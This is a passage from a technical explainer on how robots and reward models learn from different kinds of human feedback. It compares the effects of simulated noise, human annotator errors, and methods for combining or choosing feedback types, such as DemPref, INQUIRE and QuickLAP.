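The environments were six simulated robots that walk, run or swim, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. In each one, the researchers collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training. They then turned the true reward into feedback and disturbed it with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, using a single noise level n for all six kinds:

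| Kind | What the simulated person provides | How noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 10 for a clip | Noise on the grade, with a standard deviation of 10n |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Noise on both clips' rewards, which flips the answer if their order changes |
| Correction | An expert agent's better version of a clip | The same as for comparisons |
| Demonstration | The expert's clip on its own | Noise on every recorded state and action, n times their standard deviation |
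| Description | The reward for a cluster of similar moments | Noise on that reward, n times the range of rewards |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two clusters | Noise on both rewards, which flips the answer if their order changes |

A moment here means the state and action at one step. An algorithm sorted the moments into 10,000 clusters, and each description gives the average reward of one cluster.

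Without noise, descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally trained the best agents, although demonstrations won in the swimming task. Ordinary comparisons had no special advantage.

As noise increased, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with it. The rewards learned from demonstrations lost little correlation, but theirs was low to begin with.

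Correlation with the true reward was also a poor guide to the trained agents' performance. A simulated humanoid came close to the expert's score with learned rewards that correlated weakly with the true one, particularly when it learned from demonstrations, while a four-legged robot did poorly with rewards that correlated strongly. In the room with the rug, for example, the true rewards for going straight across, cutting the corner and going all the way round are 2, 9 and 10. A learned reward function that scores them 2, 10 and 9 has a correlation of 0.97 with the truth but ranks the wrong route highest. One that scores them 5, 0 and 10 has a correlation of 0.11 but ranks the right route highest. A learned reward can also fit the collected clips well but fail on movements that the agent discovers later.

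Agents often performed well even when noise had made the reward model much less accurate, so the drop in correlation for ratings and comparisons doesn't show that these kinds of feedback would produce worse robots.

### Why noise sometimes helped corrections

Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agents, especially those that learned from corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise works like label smoothing, which makes training labels slightly less certain so that a model doesn't become overconfident.

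Suppose one correction improves a clip by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and another improves it by three standard deviations. Without noise, the learner receives the same label for both, that the corrected clip is better. With noise, the corrected clip is labeled better only 53% of the time for corrections like the small one, but 98% of the time for those like the large one. The labels for tiny improvements largely cancel out, and training concentrates on the large ones.

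A detail of the set-up supports this explanation. The researchers left out comparisons between clips with nearly equal rewards but kept every correction that improved on the original, however slightly, so the corrections included more near-ties for the noise to neutralise. But each noise level had only three training runs, so some of the improvements may be luck. Training on clean corrections with softened labels would test the explanation directly.

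### Whether the errors were the same size

Metz and colleagues meant the noise level to be comparable across the six kinds of feedback, but they didn't scale it the same way for all of them. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, the noise scales with the range from the worst value to the best, while for demonstrations it scales with the standard deviation. In a sample of 10,000 normally distributed values, the range is nearly eight times the standard deviation. Cutting the noise off at the ends of each range, as they did, reduces this discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

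At a noise level of 0.5, the noise formula turns a deserved grade of 10 into 6.6 on average and a deserved 1 into 4.4. When the best possible clip is compared with the worst, the worst is preferred 22% of the time. A demonstration at the same noise level is still an expert's movement, with added jitter of about half a standard deviation.

The jitter is also a mild kind of error. The learner always treats a demonstration as better than random behaviour, which is probably true even of a shaky expert, so the noise rarely makes that label wrong. The noise is independent at each step, so much of it averages out over a clip. Metz and colleagues also added it to finished recordings, so a bad action didn't affect later steps, whereas a person who oversteers at step 10 spends the next few steps off course. They acknowledge that the jitter is a simplistic model of a poor demonstrator.

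Corrections and demonstrations used the same expert clips. Any difference in how noise affects them must therefore come from what the learner compares the clip with or how the researchers defined an error, not from the quality of the expert.

Descriptions had another advantage, probably mainly because each one gives the learner the reward for a particular kind of moment, while a rating gives one number for a whole clip and leaves the learner to work out which moments earned it. Averaging the rewards within each cluster probably helped less. Each cluster covers about 50 moments on average, since 10,000 clips of 50 steps contain half a million moments, but the noise is added after the averaging and so isn't removed by it. Averaging does reduce the noise by shrinking the range of rewards, but it also shrinks the differences between clusters.

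It is hard to imagine a person giving this feedback, because the centre of a cluster is an average of many body positions and movements and may never have occurred. Metz and colleagues concede that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. Their result is little evidence about sentences such as "keep off the rug", where the typical mistake is about what the words cover.

### Whether people err like this

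Gaussian noise mostly flips comparisons between similar clips, so Metz and colleagues warn that it may underestimate errors from misclicks and misunderstandings. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues more generally that modeling people as unbiased and noisily rational is too simple. The volunteers who told Cao and colleagues that they preferred a graceful arm movement to a higher-scoring one had a consistent bias, which random noise on the benchmark's reward wouldn't reproduce.

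Annotators also differ in how noisy their judgements are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most annotators were more consistent than random, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of careless annotators that a developer could remove.

Simulated feedback can still be a fair substitute for human feedback in simple cases. When Kharyal and colleagues trained robots on ratings from eight participants, the robots did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. This gives some reassurance about simulated ratings in two simple tasks, but it does little to support a ranking of six kinds of feedback, where a small mismatch between simulated and human feedback of one kind could change the order.

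### What a right answer is worth

Larian and colleagues measured reward ambiguity using feedback without errors. In their small grid world, each reward function is a pair of weights, which they plot as a point on a disk. Each piece of feedback removes the points inconsistent with it.

A demonstration makes many cuts in the disk at once, while a comparison makes only one. The first demonstration left only a narrow wedge, and later ones changed it little. After five queries, comparisons still left more of the disk than demonstrations did, and they came close only after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off while much larger areas remained.

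With unlimited feedback, comparisons are the most informative, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration implies only statements of the form "this route is at least as good as that one". Comparisons can supply all of those statements and also rank two bad routes, which proves that they are more informative than demonstrations. A correction can compare only routes with the same starting point. A stop is even more limited because it compares the rest of a route with standing still, so stopping a robot on the rug gives no information about a vase that the robot would never have passed.

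The choice of questions can change how the kinds of feedback rank. In grid worlds with lava, stopping the robot led to lower regret than comparing two routes when the queries were random. The informative stops came just before the robot entered the lava, which was by far the most important feature, whereas two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they crossed.

These results come from error-free answers, so they measure the benefit of a right answer without the harm from a wrong one. Adding errors can favour either comparisons or demonstrations. Suppose the learner treats answers as hard constraints, so that one wrong answer can rule out the true reward function. If 5% of comparisons are wrong, the chance that 15 are all right is 46%. A single demonstration narrows down the reward about as much as those 15 comparisons, so a person who gets half of their demonstrations wrong would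 still do slightly better. However, if the learner allows for errors, the right comparisons can outweigh the wrong ones, while a single bad demonstration has no others to offset it.

### An order that changes with the task

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, trained a simulated model car to follow paths through three homes. Programs acting as teachers gave feedback meant to keep it away from objects such as doors, stairs or chairs. Depending on the experiment, the teacher picked the best of 64 short paths, chose between the car's path and a random one, or gave a rough instruction such as "avoid doors".

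Picking the best path always took the fewest corrections. Whether choices or instructions took fewer corrections varied from home to home. Each home had a different layout and teacher, so the study can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the teacher.

The researchers tested noise only on the best-path feedback. The car still did well when the noise on the teacher's judgement had a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 2, it followed the path but ignored the doors.

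They also proved a guarantee that applies to every kind of feedback, as long as each correction points to something better than what the car did:

improvement if the car follows the correction ≥ α · improvement if the car does the best thing

If α is above zero and the car's model can express what the teacher wants, total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √T/α. Halving α doubles this limit, so the guarantee weakens gradually as α shrinks. If corrections make things worse, no positive α exists and the guarantee no longer holds. We can't use the theorem to rank kinds of feedback, because α depends on the teacher's hidden preferences and nobody can calculate it in practice.

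In two of the three homes, the car stopped improving while it was still some way from the behaviour the teacher wanted, whichever kind of feedback it received. The teachers ignored errors below a certain size, so they stopped correcting the car once its errors were smaller than that. A more demanding teacher got better behaviour but had to correct the car more often.

### The same people giving different feedback

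The most direct way to compare human errors is to have the same people judge the same things in several ways. Ghosal and colleagues did this with demonstrations and comparisons, but imposed time pressure only on the demonstrations. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a more balanced test of ratings and comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on qualities such as brushwork and composition. They graded the paintings from 1 to 5, then compared them in pairs after a two-day break.

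| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42% | 29% |
| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the panel's | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Correlation of three experts' joint ranking with the panel's | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Total time for all 15 experts | 108 hours | 7 hours |

For the second row, Zhao and colleagues converted the grades into comparisons of the same pairs. Part of the problem with ratings was that people used the scale differently, even though everyone could consult reference paintings for its levels. The experts' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their grades that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Noise centred on the right grade doesn't produce differences like these between people.

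A single expert's comparisons were more consistent than a single expert's ratings, but ratings seem to give better results for the time spent. Three experts could rate all their paintings in about 1.4 hours of combined work and reach a correlation of 0.91, while one expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and reached 0.86. The correlations aren't perfectly comparable, because each is measured against the panel's ranking from the same kind of feedback, but the comparisons took about five times as long.

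When the experts saw a pair again, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. If the slips were independent and there were no ties, the slip rate would be roughly 3% to 12%. However, neither repeated questions nor agreement between experts who trained in the same tradition can reveal a bias. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which may have improved the comparisons.

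Showing two items together can change the grades people give them. Bansal and colleagues collected grades for pairs of language model answers shown side by side, then checked which answer in each pair had the higher grade. The results disagreed with those from separately graded answers in 58% of 500 cases, counting ties. Ratings and comparisons disagreed about as often in their main study. That disagreement may therefore come less from grading than from what people notice when they see two answers at once.

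More detailed answers can also help. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people taught a robot how to serve a drink. When they could indicate how strongly they preferred one movement over another, the learned reward predicted held-out answers better than when they could only choose between the two. The study did not count mistakes.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The task has a known right answer, so mistakes can be counted. Ten people told the car which way to accelerate next, and ten others approved or disapproved of its last action. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the evaluations, although everyone had heard the solution beforehand.

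The likely reason is that people responded late. They had half a second per step by default, and a late response counted towards the next step. If the best direction changes every 20 steps and an untrained car picks left or right at random, a suggestion that arrives one step late is wrong about once in 20 times, while a verdict that arrives one step late is wrong about half the time. People may also have leaned towards praise, since 66% of their verdicts were approvals.

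Fatigue may change the order again in longer sessions. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), each participant used several methods to tell an assistive robot what they wanted. A questionnaire took about 4 minutes and open-ended comments about 6. Participants completed only about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, and the researchers describe severe fatigue. An error rate measured over the first ten comparisons could be a poor estimate of the error rate by the fortieth.

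*RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes software that collects several kinds of feedback through one interface, so the tools for a better experiment exist. That experiment would give people a known reward function, have each person spend equal time on every kind of feedback, and measure the regret of robots trained on that feedback.

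## Combining kinds of feedback to catch errors

An owner can give several kinds of feedback, such as steering the robot round the rug, comparing two videos and explaining the rule in words. The learner can then combine the evidence from all three by multiplying the likelihoods. This catches mistakes only if the mistakes in each kind of feedback have different causes and the learner has a good estimate of how reliable each kind is.

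### When two sources disagree

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether its owner minds it crossing the rug. The controls are awkward, so the owner's demonstrations point to the right answer only 70% of the time, compared with 90% for their comparisons. A demonstration multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 70/30, or about 2.3, and a comparison by 90/10, or 9. If the owner steers the robot across the rug but prefers the video in which it goes round, the odds that they mind are 9/2.3, or about 3.9 to 1.

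| The demonstration and the comparison | How often this happens | Chance that the comparison is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 66% | 95% |
| Disagree | 34% | 79% |

The robot follows the comparison whether or not the demonstration agrees with it, so it is right 90% of the time, as often as it would be without the demonstration. But the demonstration helps catch errors, because the comparison is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. If the robot asks for a second comparison whenever they disagree, its accuracy rises to 94%, and it has to ask only about a third of the time.

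A second source of feedback can reduce accuracy if the learner overestimates its reliability. A learner that assumes demonstrations are right 95% of the time follows the demonstration whenever the two sources conflict, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 70%.

Multiplying the odds also assumes that the errors are independent. Demonstrations and comparisons are a promising pair because clumsy steering shouldn't affect which video someone prefers. But a rating and a comparison of the same video both miss whatever the camera didn't show, and an unsteady hand may affect both a push and a demonstration.

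Some mistakes affect all the feedback a person gives. Suppose the robot is supposed to carry a vase, but one owner in ten thinks they are teaching it to vacuum. These owners steer the robot over the rug, prefer the video in which it crosses the rug, and tell it to go over the rug. When a demonstration and a comparison agree, they are now right only 82% of the time, though the learner still assigns a probability of 95%. However much feedback the robot collects from its owner, the odds that the feedback is right can't rise above 9 to 1, the odds that the owner understood the task. A learner that treats errors as independent will assign a probability of 99.9% after three comparisons that agree.

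### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

DemPref, a method the Stanford AI Lab presented in 2019, first uses demonstrations to form a rough prior over reward functions, because a demonstration contains much more information than a comparison. Demonstrations are often inaccurate, so DemPref then refines the prior with comparisons, which are more accurate.

In one version, each question has the person rank two new trajectories and their own demonstration. If they rank a new trajectory first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. This lets people reject their own bad demonstration directly, which seems a better way to catch an error than waiting for other evidence to outweigh it.

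Fifteen people used DemPref to teach a robot arm to reach a pad without hitting an obstacle, and also taught it with demonstrations alone. They found the arm hard to control. One robot that learned only from demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that it didn't try to reach the pad, and many participants had similar problems. The fifteen participants rated the DemPref robots much better at the task, but they didn't find the method easier to use, largely because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

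*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) cites a proof by Bıyık and colleagues that it is best to collect demonstrations before asking questions. This makes sense because a robot that already has some information can ask better questions. The result is consistent with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that demonstrations from a very unreliable person may not be worth requesting at all.

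Combining two kinds of feedback can still fail when the learner makes the same error in processing both. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who cared about a robot's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. Each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. DemPref, which learns from both, did better than the researchers' own method when it had all three features. When it lacked one, its regret rose with more answers because it treated them as feedback about the two features it had.

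### One reward model or several

The alternative that Mehta and Losey propose is a neural network that needs no list of features. It learns to score whatever the person provided above nearby alternatives:

- a demonstration above slightly distorted copies of itself
- a correction above the robot's original motion, and above distorted copies of the correction
- a preferred trajectory above the rejected one

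All three kinds of feedback then train the same reward model. In simulations with six pieces of feedback, using two of each kind led to lower regret than using six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks. The combined method had lower regret than two of the three other methods on every task, and than the third on one task. The other methods also used different learning algorithms, so the simulations are better evidence for combining feedback.

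The method assumes that people's errors have no consistent direction. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so all their demonstrations stop short. The network learns that stopping short is better than going slightly further. If the person then prefers a video of a full crossing, the learner compromises between the two, when it should treat the demonstrations as biased. Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could work out which kinds of feedback are biased, but leave this to future work.

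Metz and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model on each of their six kinds of feedback and averaged the predictions. A second version gave less weight to models whose predictions were less certain. For one simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback, so a developer wouldn't have to know in advance which kind was best. For a walking robot, though, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, and sometimes worse.

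Weighting by uncertainty probably can't remove a bias. The method measures a model's uncertainty by how much several variants of it disagree, and variants trained on the same biased feedback can all give the same wrong answer. In preliminary tests, combining a few selected kinds of feedback worked better than combining all six. But a developer who doesn't know the true reward may struggle to tell which to select.

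### Letting the robot choose the next question

A robot could also choose which kind of feedback to request. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, which chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts by selecting the question with the highest expected information gain.

INQUIRE calculates which kind of feedback to request. In three of four simulated tasks, it requested one demonstration and then almost only comparisons, which is much the same order that DemPref follows. In the fourth, where it couldn't request demonstrations, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. On average it learned better than DemPref, which always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every request had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration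 mostly repeats the first.

INQUIRE can also account for the burden on the person by maximising

expected information / log(cost of the question)

Callaghan set the cost at 20 for a demonstration and 5 for a yes-or-no verdict. Because the comparison uses the logarithm of cost, a demonstration has to provide only 1.9 times as much information to be preferred, although it costs four times as much.

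The simulated teacher in these tests never made a mistake, and INQUIRE used the same β for every kind of feedback. Callaghan acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because a poor demonstration may still be adequate, but a wrong yes-or-no verdict means the opposite of what the person intended. The tests therefore show that INQUIRE can collect correct information efficiently, but not that it can catch errors.

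Choosing the most informative question may make errors harder to catch. Suppose a misleading demonstration has left the robot 98% sure that its owner doesn't mind the rug. If comparisons are right 90% of the time, the robot expects to gain 0.05 bits of information from asking about the rug, compared with 0.53 bits if it were undecided. It will probably ask about something else and leave the mistake uncorrected. A designer could reserve some questions for checking what the robot already believes.

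Expected information is also an imperfect guide to performance. In a later simulation by Callaghan, agents learned to arrange pizza toppings. In six of nine pairings of agent and teacher, agents that asked only for demonstrations ended with higher scores than agents that chose their own questions, and in two they tied. Eleven people then taught two types of agent that chose their own questions, and one type seemed to get worse at Lunar Lander as the sessions went on.

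### Words and pushes at the same moment

Someone who grabs the steering wheel can also explain why. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, developed a way to learn from both at once. A language model decides which features the person's words are about, suggests a change μ in the weight of each, and states its confidence m, from 0 to 1. For a feature that the words are about, and with the method's constants set to 1, the update is approximately

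change in weight = (s · push + μ) / (s + 1), where s = ((1 − m) / m)²

Here "push" is how much the physical correction changed the feature. The update depends mostly on the words when the language model's confidence is high (s close to zero), and mostly on the push when its confidence is low (s large).

One participant told a simulated car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Suppose the steering lowered the feature for distance from the obstacle by 0.4, and the language model suggested raising its weight by 1:

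| Language model's confidence | Change in the weight for distance |
|---|---|
| Words ignored | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 |
| 0.8 | +0.92 |

The outcome depends on the confidence score the language model assigns to itself. Abi Nader and colleagues assume these scores are reasonably accurate and haven't tested what happens when they aren't. They report that QuickLAP avoided the harmful update in this participant's case, but they didn't study contradictory feedback systematically.

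Another participant said "coin" instead of "cone". The language model had a description of the scene, which contained a cone but no coin, and it interpreted the word correctly. The model also receives the effects of the push, which help it interpret vague remarks such as "Be careful." But this makes the words and the push less independent, because a misdirected push could distort how the model interprets the words. If the model misses the feature that the person was correcting, the method barely changes that feature's weight, so the push can't make up for the error.

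In the main study, 15 people taught the car with a steering wheel and a microphone. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than a method that used only the pushes (p = 0.040). It also learned more accurate weights than a version that told the language model about the push but updated the weights using only the model's suggestions (p = 0.015). That version had done about as well as QuickLAP in simulations and with 12 expert users. But the non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any single feature, so the pushes mattered more. Participants found QuickLAP easier to understand than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use.

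The benefit varied a lot across the driving simulations. Compared with pushes alone, QuickLAP reduced the error by 87% on a road with a cone and a puddle, but by only 23% on a three-lane road that also had another car.

### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot may prevent some errors by telling people what to pay attention to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it at very different distances from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then names a remaining feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. In simulations, this generally worked better than asking about random features.

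The method is designed to detect neglect, so it could easily miss a consistent bias. If someone always passes too close to the laptop because they can't reach any further, their movements will vary little, and the robot won't be prompted to ask.

Twelve people tested the idea by guiding a real robot arm carrying a mug. They all knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation, not the robot's ability to find the problem. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the robot's reward, on a scale from the worst available trajectory to the best.

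| Before demonstrating, people | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Received no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot's current attempt | −0.016 |
| Heard which feature the robot was unsure about | +0.021 |

The improvement depended on how the learner used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assigned a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers made the adjustment for all three groups of demonstrations, the groups no longer differed significantly. But a real robot would have little basis for the adjustment unless it had told people what to focus on. Much of the explanation's value may therefore come from identifying which parts of a demonstration are reliable.

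Explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred them, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred watching said it was easier to fix a specific path.

People could also misunderstand the robot's request. When it said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it how to work safely nearby, while others kept the mug as far away as they could. The researchers suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the name of the feature.
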